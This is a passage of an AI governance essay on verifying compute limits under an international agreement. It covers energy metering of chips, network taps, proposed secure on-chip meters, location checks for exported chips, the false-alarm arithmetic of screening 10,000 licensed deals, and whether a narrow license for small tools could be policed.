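C₁ is the declared number of operations, C₂ is the hidden number, r₁ and r₂ are the energy used per declared and hidden operation, and E₀ is overhead. The inspector can measure only the total energy, E, while the operator can influence the energy per operation, for example by changing the chip's voltage. Suppose a declared operation could plausibly take between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. An operator that declares 100 operations and uses 1 unit for each has 50 units left for hidden work.

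In the worst case for Nvidia's A100, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format. Inspectors could reduce it to about 6 percent by re-running the declared work and restricting how the chip operates. In a data center with 1,000 chips, about 60 chips' worth of hidden work could still go undetected.

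Inspectors could also tap the network. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest recording random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips, because a full record could fill a one-terabyte drive within 10 seconds. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to capture all traffic between a data center and the outside world, but does not cover how inspectors would re-run the captured work. For a hosted scan reader, a tap would at least provide a third count of scans to compare with the seller's and the hospital's records.

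None of these signals reveals what a permitted model is being used for. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect chips to behave almost identically whether a model is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. If an army used a registered translation tool, the power readings would look like those from ordinary translation.

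### Controls built into chips

Chips that counted and reported their own operations would let inspectors check compliance with compute limits more directly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 such mechanisms and finds that those most useful for verifying a treaty are the least developed. One proposed design would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of the area of an H100, but no working prototype of a secure meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that the meters would take about four more years to become common enough.

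Existing chips have performance counters, but their makers designed them for debugging, and an operator might be able to alter the readings. The counters are therefore more useful for monitoring a cooperative cloud company than for monitoring a state that is trying to hide something.

Location checks are closer to being ready for use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes measuring the delay in a chip's reply and asking buyers at short notice to send back chips. A clinic that had resold its processors could not comply. If an agency granted a specific license for hardware, these checks could give inspectors an alternative to counting boxes, which smugglers might have filled with dummy servers. But the checks only detect violations, so someone would still have to impose a penalty.

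### Screening 10,000 deals

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. As an illustration, suppose buyers make 10,000 licensed deals in a year and 20 of them involve diversion. A check catches 90 percent of the diverted deals and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones:

- diverted deals flagged: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- honest deals flagged: 0.05 × 9,980 = 499

Only 18 of the 517 flagged deals, about 3.5 percent, would actually be diverted, and the check would miss two others. A bank that stopped every flagged payment would block about 28 honest buyers for each diverted deal it caught. A more sensitive check could catch at most two more diverted deals, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5 percent would eliminate about 450 false alarms.

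A second check with the same accuracy, applied only to the flagged deals, would leave about 16 diverted deals and 25 honest ones flagged, which is few enough to investigate. But this estimate assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both relied on the seller's records, false records could get past both, as forged documents did at Halkbank.

Checking tools instead of deals would also reduce the workload. If the 10,000 deals involved 200 tools, a check with the same false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 10 tools. Officials would still need to spot-check buyers, because a clinic can misuse a correctly registered tool.

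False alarms add up when many chips are monitored continuously. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be higher or lower, since the chip was idle for most of the test and did declared inference for less than half an hour.

### Whether the line would hold

Supporters can argue that the license doesn't have to separate every narrow model from every general one. The imaging company's scan reader is far below the compute ceiling and accepts only images. If the seller delivers the model and it runs in a member state, examiners can inspect the file and a hospital can confirm that nobody has changed it. No buyer could use it to write code or design a virus. The technical body could refuse anything less clear, which would block some trade but wouldn't let a frontier model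 through. Hidden laboratories would still be a problem, as they would under a total ban. Ansari argues that inspectors should aim, as nuclear inspectors do, to make tampering evident rather than impossible, and they could probably do that for a tool this simple.

Opponents can reply that buyers increasingly want products built on general models, including for translation and medical notes. A license that covered only small models trained from scratch would exclude many of the most useful tools. Hospitals and exporters would press officials to admit more, and each addition would depend on the things that are hardest to verify, which are a model's generality, the origin of its training data and the buyer's purpose. Every hospital that was refused would complain, while a wrongly approved model might cause no visible harm for years. Chips with secure meters may not arrive in time to help. They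 would take five and a half years on the most optimistic estimate, and over that period the ceiling on computing power would have to fall by a factor of about 400 just to keep up with algorithms that become three times as efficient each year.

The opponents' argument is convincing against a broad license for useful AI, but much less convincing against one limited to small tools that run in member states. The narrower license looks possible to police with mostly existing methods. Whether it would be worth the trouble depends on how much worse small tools are than products built on general models. The difference may be modest for marking tumors on scans, but it is probably large for translation.
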